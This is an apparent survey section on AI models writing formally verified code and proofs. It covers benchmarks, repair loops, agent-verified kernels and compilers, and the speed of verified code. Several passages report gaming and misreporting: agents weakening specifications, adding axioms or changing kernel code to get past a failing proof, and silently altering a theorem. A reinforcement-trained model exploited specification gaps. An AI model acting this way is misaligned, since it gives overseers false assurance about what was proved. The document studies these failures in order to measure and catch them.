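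This is a single experiment, in which Rinard supervised one agent on one compiler and had it build each version once. Rinard also invented credible compilation, and he decided through his prompts when a proved version was good enough. The agent always wrote the certified version first, which may have made the proved version easier. Rinard warns that another agent, supervisor or compiler could give different numbers. A tenfold gap is too large to be due to chance alone, but its size could change quickly if agents become better at proofs.

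### Which route suits which generator

In CompCert, Leroy found that proving a checker correct worked especially well for advanced optimisations, but less well for basic ones and for plain translation between languages, so his team proved most of those passes directly. Rinard agrees about plain translation, but even his basic optimisations took less work with certificates. One likely reason is that Axon uses the same checker for every optimisation, whereas the effort put into a checker made for one pass benefits only that pass.

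A direct proof works best for a generator that is simple and rarely changes. Axon's basic translation steps are like this, and their proofs mostly go through the language's constructs one by one. Every change to a proved generator means repairing its proof, so a team that adjusts its optimisations every week would spend most of its time on repairs. Rinard suggests using certificates while an optimisation is still changing and proving it correct once it has settled.

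Certificates become more attractive as the reasoning inside the generator gets harder, provided the result is easy to check, as it is in register allocation. They help less when checking takes as much reasoning as the optimisation.

If a build must always produce code, at least one path through the generator needs a proof that it succeeds, which a certificate cannot provide. Axon combines a proved basic translation with certified optimisations that the compiler can drop. In safety-critical work, a tool that sometimes produces no code may still be acceptable if engineers can deal with the failure before release, but not if the code has to be generated while the system is running.

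Nobody can prove that a language model will always write correct code, so everything it writes needs a check, with whatever certificate the checker requires. If the model is writing a new function from a specification, there may be no older version to fall back on, and a rejection would then leave the project without code for that task.

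## How often do language models write code and proofs that a verifier accepts?

A project that uses a language model as its generator needs to know the model's acceptance rate. Published rates range from under 4 per cent to over 95 per cent, partly because researchers set the models three different jobs:

- Filling in annotations. The model gets a specification and a finished program, and adds the invariants and assertions that the solver needs, like the two `invariant` lines in the sum loop.
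- Proving given code. The program or theorem already exists, but the proof is long and may need lemmas of its own.
- Writing code and proof together. The model gets only a specification. Researchers call this *vericoding*.

Models improved fastest at adding the annotations a verifier needs to existing programs. DafnyBench tests this on 782 Dafny programs with their annotations removed. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, got 68 per cent of them past the verifier. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, and 96 per cent of the programs were solved by at least one of the nine models they tested.

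### The repair loop

Nearly all of these experiments let the model try again after a rejection. In the vericoding benchmark, the loop works as follows:

1. A script sends the model the specification, with marked gaps for the code, the proof and any helper definitions.
2. The model returns text for each gap, and the script inserts it into the original file, so the model cannot edit the specification.
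3. A filter rejects known tricks, such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof.
4. The verifier checks the file. If it accepts, the task counts as solved.
5. Otherwise the script sends back the failed file with the error messages, and the model makes another attempt, usually up to a total of five.

Repeated runs of the verifier matter even for strong models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved code from real systems in Verus, only 3 per cent of its successful proofs passed on the first run, and one took 50 runs.

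### Vericoding in 2025

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, library documentation and earlier benchmarks, and used language models to translate many of them between Dafny, Verus and Lean. They tested the models on the specifications that survived quality checks. These are the results from September 2025:

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
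| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| HumanEval exercises, at least one model | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| HumanEval exercises, best single model | 72.8% | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| Big-number arithmetic, at least one model | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

(HumanEval is a set of 164 short exercises, originally in Python. The Lean column leaves out 4,006 further tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 41.8 per cent.)

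People usually quote the pooled figures, but these allow each task about 45 attempts by nine models. The rows for the best single model are more relevant to a team that uses one model.

Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gaps between languages. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, whereas Verus checks Rust's machine integers, so it requires a proof that nothing overflows. Verus also separates the types used in specifications from those in running code, and automatic translation often confused the two. Verus is newer than Dafny, so models have trained on less of it. For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models have trained mostly on mathematics rather than programs. A person writing Lean sees the remaining goals after every step, but the models received them at most five times per task.

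Part of the gap may come from the translation problem rather than from proving. Suppose a Dafny specification asks for a function that returns x + y. If a translator changes the inputs and output to 32-bit integers without limiting their values, some sums will not fit, so no correct program exists and any model will fail the task.

### The same Lean tasks in 2026

Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the Lean tasks, taken from the groups with the most reliable specifications. The rerun used the original five-attempt loop, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent of the tasks, hardly more than the 22.5 per cent GPT-5 had solved in 2025.

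Yao then let the model reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. GPT-5.4 solved 60.3 per cent within ten calls to the model and 95.0 per cent within fifty. More feedback from Lean cannot explain the improvement at ten calls, because GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than four submissions in those calls, while the old loop allowed up to five. It spent most of its tool calls looking up lemmas.

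The number of calls allowed can greatly change the measured success rate. On the 62 big-number tasks, GPT-5.4 had solved 20 (32 per cent) after 20 calls, 42 after 30 and 54 (87 per cent) after 50. A larger budget helped weaker models much less. With 50 calls, GPT-5.4-mini reached 57.0 per cent over all 423 tasks and Gemini 3 Flash 38.1 per cent.

The 27 per cent figure for Lean is out of date, and it was probably lower than what models could achieve even in 2025. The 95 per cent figure may be too high, because GPT-5.4 is newer than the benchmark and may have been trained on some of the tasks or their solutions. Yao considers this part of the benchmark effectively saturated. GPT-5.4 was a mid-tier model at the time, so stronger models may need fewer calls.

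### Proving real systems code

Most vericoding solutions are less than 100 lines long. VeruSAGE-Bench, the set of Verus tasks mentioned in the discussion of decidable logic, is closer to engineering work. Yang and colleagues put each function or lemma in a file with everything it depends on and removed every proof. The average file has 954 lines, including 498 of specification, and the original developers needed 54 lines of proof.

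With a general coding agent, success on the 849 tasks ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 94 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus took about 15 minutes and cost $13.65 per task. It is unlikely to have succeeded by recalling published proofs, because it also proved 93 per cent of the tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system that was not yet public when Yang and colleagues started their study.

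These tasks still contain a good deal of human help. In 460 of them the developers had split the proof into lemmas, and the standard version keeps the statements of those lemmas while deleting their proofs. When Yang and colleagues deleted the statements too, Opus fell from 92 to 87 per cent on the same 460 tasks, and its average cost rose to $52. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 71 to 57 per cent. The table shows Opus's results for some of the projects:

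| Project | Specification lines per task | All tasks, lemma statements kept | Tasks with lemmas, statements deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil library (temporal logic) | 29 | 100%, $1.86 | 100%, $1.50 |
| IronKV (key-value store) | 141 | 96%, $9.78 | 97%, $21.50 |
| NRKernel (page table) | 676 | 91%, $22.30 | 84%, $85.20 |
| Atmosphere (operating system) | 731 | 93%, $15.60 | 96%, $59.20 |
| Anvil controller (manages computer clusters) | 2,037 | 83%, $32.87 | 41%, $96.30 |

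(The last two columns cover different sets of tasks, which is how a rate can rise when the help disappears.)

The costs include failed attempts. On the Anvil controller without lemma statements, Opus proved 24 of 58 tasks, so each success cost about $230.

A lemma statement is only one or a few lines long, but finding it can be the hardest part of the proof. The Anvil proofs depend on strengthening invariants, as the leader-election proof in Ivy did. A model that receives the strengthened statement only has to prove it. Otherwise, it has to identify the need to prove a stronger statement than the task asks for. Yang and colleagues found that both Claude models often failed to do this.

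Other failures of Sonnet 4.5 were traced to two common practices in real code. One storage system uses a macro that generates definitions during compilation, and the model did not work out what the macro would produce. NRKernel hides many definitions and provides lemmas about them instead, but the model kept trying to see the hidden definitions. Opus gave up on one Anvil task after spending more than $500.

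Sonnet 4.5's successful proofs were also longer than necessary, with a median of 24 added lines compared with 9 for the human developers. In one 21-line proof, 16 lines were unnecessary because the solver could reach the conclusion from a single library lemma. The model often seems unable to predict which steps the solver can do alone, so it writes out more of them and relies on Verus to check the proof.

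Failed proofs sometimes revealed that the statement being proved was false. Atmosphere's developers had left some lemmas unproved, including one that removing the first element of a list leaves no other copy of it. After several rejections, Sonnet 4.5 noticed that the list [1, 1] is a counterexample and proposed adding the condition that the list has no duplicates. It found five such faults in one file, and the developers confirmed all five.

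### Theorems from seL4

The seL4 proofs make a harder test because Isabelle leaves more of the steps to the person writing the proof. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained a small model with about 7 billion parameters on existing seL4 proofs. It does not write a whole proof at once:

1. The model reads the current goals and suggests 128 possible next steps.
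2. Isabelle tries each one. A repair program adjusts the steps that fail, for example by replacing a lemma name that does not exist with a similar one that does.
3. Two tools look for counterexamples to the new goals, and the system drops any goal that turns out to be false.
4. The search continues from the most promising states. If it gets stuck, it passes the best ones to Sledgehammer, Isabelle's interface to automatic provers.

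The system proved 77.6 per cent of the test theorems, against 40.3 per cent for Sledgehammer alone. The rate was 89.0 per cent on a random sample of theorems, whose neighbours were in the training data, and 69.8 per cent on theorems from parts of the project absent from that data. A team starting a new module will probably get a rate closer to the lower figure.

The theorems the system proved account for only 36.2 per cent of the lines of human proof, because it did best on short proofs. It proved about 20 per cent of the theorems whose human proof exceeds ten lines. He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save experts 79.8 per cent of their proof-writing effort, but this counts a one-line theorem as much as a fifty-line one, so the 36.2 per cent figure is more useful for planning work. Nearly all of the estimated saving comes from theorems that the system proves without help.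 When they supplied the first 90 per cent of each human proof, the success rate rose only to 86.0 per cent.

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained another model of about the same size, AutoReal-Prover, to write a complete proof in one go and explain each step. It proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems that the seL4 project lists as important, and 53.88 per cent of 451 theorems from three security-related projects. The previous best result on seL4 was 27.06 per cent, but on a different and smaller set of theorems, so the improvement is hard to measure. He and colleagues also used different theorems, so their figure is not comparable either. Both systems run on a company's own machines, which matters when the code is confidential.

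In both studies, people had already written the theorem statements and built the surrounding library, so the experiments resemble VeruSAGE-Bench with its lemma statements provided.

### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads run at once, and the fastest ones are close to machine code. *LARK*, by Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), describes a system that proves in Lean that a kernel computes the same result as a short reference program in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. People write and check a model of the GPU once, along with the meaning of each instruction in PTX, CUDA and HIP. An agent then divides each new kernel into segments and proves them one at a time.

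An example is a GPU matrix multiplication of about 300 lines. Its threads copy a block of data into shared memory, multiply it, and then copy in the next block. If the code lacks the instruction that makes all threads wait before the next copy, one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. Tests can miss this because the threads may always finish in time on a particular GPU. But the proof fails and shows which two threads collide.

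The open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced fully verified code for 10 of 12 simple kernels, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for all 5 kernels that combine several operations. Zhang, Nie and colleagues also checked ten kernels from widely used software for running language models. Nine passed, and the tenth had a previously unreported data race. All ten verdicts were right, but the samples are too small to estimate rates.

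LARK keeps these proofs manageable by supporting fewer kernels and proving less about them. It treats the threads between two waiting points as if they ran one after another. This is valid only if the threads never interfere, so LARK rejects every kernel with a race, even a harmless one. It also assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited memory, so its proofs don't cover rounding errors or writes outside the allocated memory.

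### Filtering the code as the model writes it

All these systems check a program after the model has written it, whereas *constrained decoding* checks it as the model writes. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. The decoder removes the tokens that could not lead to a legal program, and the model picks from the rest.

A grammar is enough to prevent missing brackets, but enforcing types is harder. Suppose `s` is a string in TypeScript and the model has written `let n: number = s.`. The decoder should allow `length`, which is a number. It should also allow `split`, which returns an array, because the model could then write `.length` to get a number. The decoder can safely block a token only if no continuation would work. If it also blocks tokens when this is uncertain, it rejects correct programs, as an incomplete checker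 does.

In 2025, Niels Mündler and colleagues built a decoder of this kind for TypeScript. They found that about 94 per cent of compilation errors in model-written code were type errors, which a grammar cannot catch. Their decoder cut compilation errors by more than half on two sets of short exercises. The share of programs that passed the exercises' tests rose much less, since a well-typed program can still compute the wrong result.

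The method would be hard to extend to full specifications. In Dafny, a loop's invariants come before its body, so a decoder would have to judge the invariants before the body is generated. The benefit also shrinks as models improve. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, o4-mini's final output contained syntax errors in 38 per cent of tasks, GPT-5's in 16 per cent, and Sonnet 4.5's in 0.9 per cent.

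### Specifications that are too easy

A high acceptance rate means little if the specification is weak or the model can weaken it. When Yang and colleagues left out a tool that detects forbidden changes, Sonnet 4 broke the rules on 14 per cent of tasks, for example by assuming what it had to prove. With the tool, the rate was below 1.5 per cent for every model. Such tools do not help when the original specification is too weak. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of accepted solutions by hand and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent badly translated. The problem grows when developers train a model on the verifier's verdicts. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) reports that such training raised a model's success in Dafny from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but that the model had learned to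 exploit gaps in the specifications. After Tan removed the faulty tasks, a new training run raised success from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. Running ordinary tests on accepted programs, as some of the vericoding tasks allow, catches some of these problems.

### What the proof requirement costs in lost tasks

The cleanest way to measure this part of the checkability tax would be to give one model the same tasks twice, checking its answers once with tests and once with a verifier. HumanEval allows a rough version of this comparison. Anthropic reported in June 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 92 per cent of the exercises in Python. A year later, the best single model in the vericoding benchmark solved 72.8 per cent of them in Dafny, 15.5 per cent in Verus and 3.7 per cent in Lean. Taken at face value, the gaps were 19 percentage points in Dafny, 76 in Verus and 88 in Lean.

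These figures have errors in both directions. The models in the vericoding benchmark were newer and had five attempts, so the gap would be wider with equal models and effort. But faulty translations made some of the tasks harder than the originals. For Verus, the faulty translations and the simple repair loop may account for much of the gap. When Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a coding agent and 74 HumanEval programs with hand-written Verus specifications, it proved 92 per cent of them. The model did not have to write the code, but Bursuc and colleagues found that models write the code easily and struggle mainly with the proof.

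Yao's result gives a firmer limit. No model can pass the tests on more than 100 per cent of tasks, so requiring a Lean proof lowered GPT-5.4's success rate by at most 5 percentage points on those 423 tasks, provided that the accepted programs do what the specification writers intended. Most of the remaining overhead on these tasks is the extra computation.

VeruSAGE-Bench allows a more direct measurement, because the developers had already proved every task in Verus. Each failure therefore comes from the proof alone. Opus 4.5 failed on 6 per cent of tasks with the lemma statements, and on 13 per cent of the tasks that had lemma statements when these were withheld. On the Anvil controller without lemma statements, the failure rate was 59 per cent. The developers had written this code to be verified, so failure rates would probably be higher on ordinary code.

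## What happens to the proof burden when AI agents write the proofs of a whole system?

In most of these benchmarks, the model proves one theorem at a time, and someone else has written the statement. A team that verifies a whole system also has to invent the intermediate statements and make them fit together. Agents did much of this work in three projects from 2026. One verified an operating-system kernel, another a single compiler pass, and the third ported a verified compiler from Rocq to Lean.

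### A kernel verified down to its machine code

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verify xv6, the teaching operating system that Hyperkernel's designers had reworked to make its proof automatic. Claude Code agents wrote the proofs in Rocq.

The main theorem guarantees that if a user types `echo hello world`, the console can only output `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. Proving this required proving that the kernel starts processes, handles interrupts and recovers its file system after a power failure, and that the shell and `echo` are correct. The theorem also covers several other commands, pipes between them, and files that survive a reboot. It doesn't guarantee that any output ever appears, or that one process cannot spy on another.

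The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the whole proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,166 of these, and agents wrote the other 1,266,274, about 190 for every line of the kernel. However, 263,801 of the agents' lines are about the shell and other user programs, and 265,349 are a framework that is not specific to xv6. The 724,667 lines about the kernel itself come to about 109 proof lines per kernel line, more than five times the ratio for seL4.

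Part of the reason is that the proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The agents therefore had to justify GCC's optimisations. For example, one line of C finds a process's position in a table by subtracting two addresses and dividing by 360, the size of an entry. A proof about the C code would only have to deal with that division, but GCC replaces it with faster operations. It shifts the difference right by three places, which divides it by 8, and multiplies the result by a constant M chosen so that 45 × M = 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. If the difference is 720, the shift gives 90, which is 2 × 45, and the multiplication gives 2.

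The hardware model uses the formal processor description that RISC-V International has adopted, which is written in a language called Sail. The description breaks each instruction into steps, such as fetching it and translating its address, and another core, the disk or an interrupt may act between any two steps. *Concurrent separation logic* makes this manageable by requiring the proof of each piece of code to own the memory that the code uses. Suppose several cores increment a counter protected by a lock. When one core takes the lock, its proof gains ownership of the counter and can ignore the other cores during the load, the addition and the store. The proof must give up ownership of the counter for the core to release the lock.

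Kaashoek and Zeldovich also made the proof fit the code, even where changing the code would have been easier. When xv6 starts a program, it reads from the program's file how much memory to set up. If a malicious file specifies a huge size, the kernel runs out of memory before it can reach a reserved page at the top of the address space and crash, because it allocates real memory for every page on the way up. A bounds check would have made the proof easier, but the agents instead proved that memory runs out first.

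### What the two researchers did

The project took 102 days, including building the framework. The surviving records contain 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Most were simply requests for an agent to finish the proof of some function. The prompts total about 160,000 words, and the agents wrote about eight lines of Rocq for each of those words.

The longer prompts settled design questions. Agents did well once a function had a clear specification, but they were poor at inventing abstractions and at deciding which code should own which shared memory. In the file system, for example, they described every operation by its effect on disk blocks, which made the statements too long to work with. They finished the proofs only after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them define inodes (the kernel's records of individual files), directories and a file tree, and state the results in those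 terms.

Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal, which they could write only because they had seen the failure. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each. Another time, an agent spent two days on the design of one proof without making progress. Two more agents then reviewed its design documents, and about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours produced a plan that the first agent carried out in two hours.

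The agents also produced results that looked better than they were. One agent, unable to prove a buggy function correct, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get past the problem. Late in the project, the crash-recovery theorem turned out to be empty because it assumed that every reboot started with a fresh disk instead of the disk the crash had left. An agent had noted this in a long design document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. They found out when they asked an agent to archive the documents of finished subprojects.

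The proof uncovered ten bugs in the kernel, one in the `grep` program, and a fault in the Sail model of the processor. For instance, the kernel did not clear a core's instruction cache before running user code, so the core could execute instructions left over from an earlier program.

The agents ran for 2,153 hours, including time spent waiting for Rocq. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the project also rented several virtual machines. The same computing may cost far more at metered rates, so the subscription price is an unreliable guide for other teams' budgets.

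### A compiler pass with a human proof to copy

CertiCoq is a compiler for the functional language built into Rocq. One of its passes names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes r = g(x) followed by f(r). *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Code to prove this pass correct. The work took about 96 hours and produced a 7,783-line proof. It was modeled on a proof of a related pass that Paraskevopoulou and a colleague published in 2021. That earlier proof is 5,294 lines long and took experts several months, but they also had to invent the method.

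The agent depended heavily on the earlier proof. When Paraskevopoulou first asked it to complete an abandoned attempt of about 1,200 lines, it stalled. It succeeded after she told it to start again and follow the structure of the published proof. Its first version of the main theorem was still unusable because it left out the code that runs after the translated fragment, so the result for one part of a program could not be applied inside a larger program. The agent corrected the statement when she pointed this out.

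The published proof also covers programs that never stop. It limits the number of steps the source program can take and shows that whenever the source reaches its limit, the translation reaches a limit at least as large. This fails for the new pass, because applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source and only two in the translation. The agent removed the limit from the theorem and filled the gap with a zero, without reporting the difficulty. The change was noticed only during the proof of the top-level theorem, and the agent later produced a counterexample showing that the old method could not work. The finished theorem covers only programs that stop, so it would still hold if the pass turned an endless program into one that ends.

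### Moving CompCert from Rocq to Lean

In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how one expert and many parallel agents moved the verified core of the CompCert C compiler to Lean in about six weeks. The agents worked from a complete proof and turned 149,038 lines of Rocq into 391,963 lines of Lean. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction, and 88.8 per cent were about organising the work.

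The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. The first review found 1,091 theorems whose statements had become simply `True`, which is trivial to prove. Lean had accepted the files because it cannot check whether a translated statement means the same as the original. Finding and repairing such errors took about 59 per cent of the recorded tokens. The reviews missed that a theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two of its assumptions. The agents found this smaller error later by constructing a counterexample.

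When the expert stopped the automatic proving, 471 of the 4,908 proof obligations were still open. The expert then started new sessions for particular files and allowed longer time limits, and the agents found the remaining proofs. No theorem connects the Lean definitions to the Rocq ones. Instead, Wang and colleagues compiled 18,807 test programs with both compilers, which produced the same intermediate code every time.

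They then gave an agent 24 hours of working time on each compiler to make the compiled programs faster while keeping the correctness theorem. The best Lean version reduced running time by 11.7 per cent on 29 small programs, compared with 2.3 per cent for the best Rocq version. The agent completed 106 full builds in Lean and 40 in Rocq, so it had more chances to try ideas in Lean. These figures include any initial difference between the two compilers, and Wang and colleagues ran only one trial on each. But in both runs, the agent changed a verified compiler and repaired its proof within days.

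### Length and human effort

| Project | What the agents proved | Lines from agents | Elapsed time | Recorded human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | Kernel of 6,657 lines, plus user programs | 1,266,274 | 102 days | 6,058 prompts from two researchers |
| CertiCoq | One compiler pass | 7,783 | About 96 hours | Guidance and review, hours not logged |
| CompCert port | 149,038 lines of Rocq, in Lean | 391,963 | About six weeks | 1,071 interactions, three of them technical |

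When people wrote the proofs, effort grew in proportion to the number of lines, but the length of a proof is no longer a usable estimate of the human work behind it. At the seL4 team's rate of 165,000 lines in 11 person-years, the agents' part of the xv6 proof would have taken about 84 person-years. Even if Kaashoek and Zeldovich had both worked on all 102 days, they would have spent 204 person-days, a little under one working year.

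Proof length is also an unreliable measure of difficulty. After finishing the Rocq proof of xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent port it to Lean, which made it about half as long, but CompCert became 2.6 times as long in Lean. Agents also lengthened the xv6 proof on purpose by replacing short commands that search for a proof with explicit steps that Rocq can check faster.

The remaining human work is harder to measure because none of the three projects recorded the hours people spent. Prompt counts leave out the time spent reading and thinking before typing. In all three projects, though, the errors that the proof assistant accepted were in statements, not in proofs. To know what the main xv6 theorem means, a reader has to understand 4,627 lines of definitions and a processor model of about 21,000 lines, but none of the proofs.

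Careful reading cannot show whether the model matches real hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests against an emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their model of the disk handled requests strictly in order, but the emulated disk did not. They had to change the model and then the disk driver's proofs.

### What still grows with the proof

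Checking the whole xv6 development takes about 81 minutes on 24 cores. Agents and people wait for the checker, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept asking agents to find slow proofs and speed them up. They also gave each function its own proof file so that Rocq can check many functions at once. Checking the Lean version is about five times faster.

Agents also have to read what other agents have written. In the xv6 project they read about 174 billion tokens and produced 235 million, a ratio of more than 700 to one. Nearly all of the input was cached from earlier requests, and cached input usually costs less than new input. Storing the files costs little by comparison, since 1.6 million lines at 60 characters each would take up about 100 megabytes.

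Repairing the proofs took less time than their length suggests. Any change to the C code moves addresses throughout the compiled kernel, so proofs about functions that nobody touched can fail. This happened 26 times. The median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the 25 repairs with usable records took 1.8 per cent of the agents' time. The longest repair took 12.2 hours because the C code had gained a new check, which required a change to a specification.

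Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that changing specifications was the slowest part of the work, since changing one affects every file that uses it. The seL4 team had the same experience with reply capabilities. Most of the xv6 repairs were mechanical, so they do not show how much work a redesign on that scale would take.

### How far the results generalise

All three projects had unusually good conditions. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and he and Zeldovich had worked on verified file systems together for years. Paraskevopoulou had co-written the proof that her agent copied, and the CompCert agents could consult a finished proof of every theorem. Paraskevopoulou lists a related proof and an expert guide among the conditions for her result and leaves open whether it would hold without them. The xv6 project is the best evidence that it would, because nobody had verified that kernel before, but the plan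 for its file-system proof still followed earlier work by the same researchers.

Teams that give up seldom write a paper about it, so a project cannot judge from three successes how likely it is to finish. Agents succeed more widely at proving single theorems that people have already stated. The agent in Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), *RAIN*, proved 90.3 per cent of a sample of theorems from open-source Rocq projects.

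### Whether verified systems still need a simpler design

Hyperkernel and xv6 are similar kernels that were verified in different ways. Hyperkernel requires the caller of `dup` to name a free slot, while the verified xv6 still searches for one, and the proof shows that it returns the lowest. The xv6 proof also allows several cores, interrupts inside the kernel and ordinary C pointers. Apart from fixing bugs, Kaashoek and Zeldovich made only small changes to xv6, such as removing a debugging shortcut that listed processes without taking the necessary locks.

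Hyperkernel needed 197 lines of invariants for the checker, while the xv6 kernel needed 724,667 lines of specifications and proofs. If agents can write specifications and proofs on that scale for a few thousand dollars, avoiding them is a weaker reason to restrict a system's design than it was in 2017. The stronger reason now is that a simpler design has fewer invariants. The xv6 proof has 30 groups of invariants, and agents did worst at deciding what those invariants should be.

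Some restrictions also give guarantees that the xv6 proof lacks. Every Hyperkernel system call finishes within a fixed number of steps, whereas the xv6 theorem would still hold for a kernel whose calls never returned.

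## Does code written to be checkable run slower or do less?

The xv6 theorem holds no matter how slowly the kernel runs, and most other specifications don't limit running time either. A generator that only has to pass the checker can therefore produce slow code. Its code may also do less than unverified code if the developers leave out features that are hard to verify.

### Accepted programs that run out of time

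Breen and colleagues measured speed on the 250 competition problems described in the first section. Their agent, AxDafny, uses a repair loop like the one in the vericoding benchmark, but allows up to 20 attempts per problem and gives the model a page of lessons from earlier attempts. A second model checks for cheating that simple filters miss, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true. AxDafny raised the share of accepted problems from 11.6 per cent with a single attempt by GPT-5.5 to 56.4 per cent. The share rose from 13 to 75 per cent on easy problems, from 14 to 52 on medium ones and from 4 to 28 on hard ones.

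Breen and colleagues then compiled accepted programs into Python and ran them on the original competition tests. Of the 75 easy solutions, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. Only 6 of the 52 medium solutions passed. No program gave a wrong answer. On the competition's public leaderboard, GPT-5.2 passes the ordinary tests on 90 per cent of the easy problems and 52 per cent of the medium ones, though with different code and a slightly different set of problems.

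The first section gave two causes of slow code. Specifications without time limits let the agent choose a slow method that is easier to verify, and Dafny's Python versions of types such as sets and maps are slow. The results don't show how much each cause contributes, because a timeout doesn't show whether a program needed slightly more time or a thousand times more. The pass rate fell from 43 per cent on easy problems to 12 per cent on medium ones, which suggests slow methods, since harder problems more often need a clever one. But medium problems may also leave less time to spare, so the slow types could explain the drop. Rewriting the same methods by hand in plain Python would help to tell the two causes apart.

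An experiment with a different tool holds the compiler fixed. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents a language in which people write only specifications. A model writes the Dafny code and proofs, and must also prove that the specification allows only one output for each input, so two accepted programs for the same specification can differ in speed but not in results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each implemented three specifications, then tried once to speed up their code without breaking the proofs. The table gives running times in seconds.

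| Task | Claude, first version | Claude, after speed-up | GPT-6, first version | GPT-6, after speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.65 | 0.13 | over 900 | 47.84 |
| Compressing 4 MB of text | 0.91 | 0.63 | crashed | 25.63 |
| Interpreter, a billion steps | 76.9 | 18.5 | 211.7 | 189.3 |
| Interpreter, finding primes | 23.6 | 6.6 | over 900 | 61.7 |

Claude's final Sudoku solver was nearly 370 times faster than GPT-6's, although Dafny had accepted both and the same compiler had translated them. One program that Dafny had proved correct crashed with a stack overflow, because the proof places no limit on memory use.

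Claude's faster programs cost $1,026 to produce at list prices, while GPT-6's cost $47. Speeding up Claude's interpreter alone cost $546 and increased its proof from 655 lines to 2,564. Henniger and colleagues leave open whether GPT-6's programs would have been as fast with the same budget. They did not time unverified programs, so the experiment shows only that a verified program can be made faster than the first version accepted.

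### Verified systems against unverified ones

Experts who set out to match the speed of existing software have often come close:

| Verified code | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IronRSL, a replicated service in Dafny | A Go version of the same kind of protocol | Peak throughput up to 2.4 times lower |
| IronKV, a key-value store in Dafny | Redis | 25–75% of its throughput |
| Node replication, a concurrency library in Verus | The unverified original | About the same |
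| Persistent log in Verus | Intel's libpmemlog | About the same |
| Memory allocator in Verus | mimalloc, written in C | Between equal and 14 times slower |
| SHA-3 hashing in Rust | Microsoft's C version | 8% faster |
| SHA-256 hashing in Rust | Microsoft's C version | About 40% slower |
| ML-KEM encryption in Rust | Microsoft's C version | 1.3–1.4 times faster |
| Programs compiled by CompCert | The same programs compiled by GCC | 7% slower than -O1, 12% slower than -O2 |

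The first two systems are from the IronFleet project, which took about 3.7 person-years. Adding batching, which groups requests to raise throughput, took two to three person-months. IronFleet's developers noted that they had to prove every optimisation correct, so the same amount of effort produces fewer of them.

The three Rust results are from Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*. They verified 16,700 lines of Rust, either taken from Microsoft's cryptographic library, SymCrypt, or written for it. A tool translates the Rust into Lean, where AI agents write the proofs. The first hard component took about six months. By 2026, adding an algorithm took about a week of agent work and a few days of human review, and proofs cost a few dollars per line of Rust.

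Not every difference between two implementations comes from verification. The Rust version of ML-KEM uses vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. The C version of SHA-256 is faster than the Rust one, and its core routine is optimised with such instructions. A verified page table written in Verus removed entries much more slowly than its unverified counterpart, but only because it also freed tables that had become empty.

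Verified cryptography matched the speed of unverified code before AI agents wrote proofs. *EverCrypt* (Protzenko, Parno and colleagues, 2019) presents a library whose implementations match or exceed the speed of the best unverified ones. Its 29,000 lines of C and 14,000 of assembly took 124,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs to produce. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, by a different team, also reports that verified code can match hand-tuned OpenSSL, but adds that it had not been widely adopted by 2021. Verified code is not as fast for every algorithm. In Ho and colleagues' tests, HACL*, the verified C library that EverCrypt draws on, took about twelve times as long as the unverified reference code on one encryption scheme.

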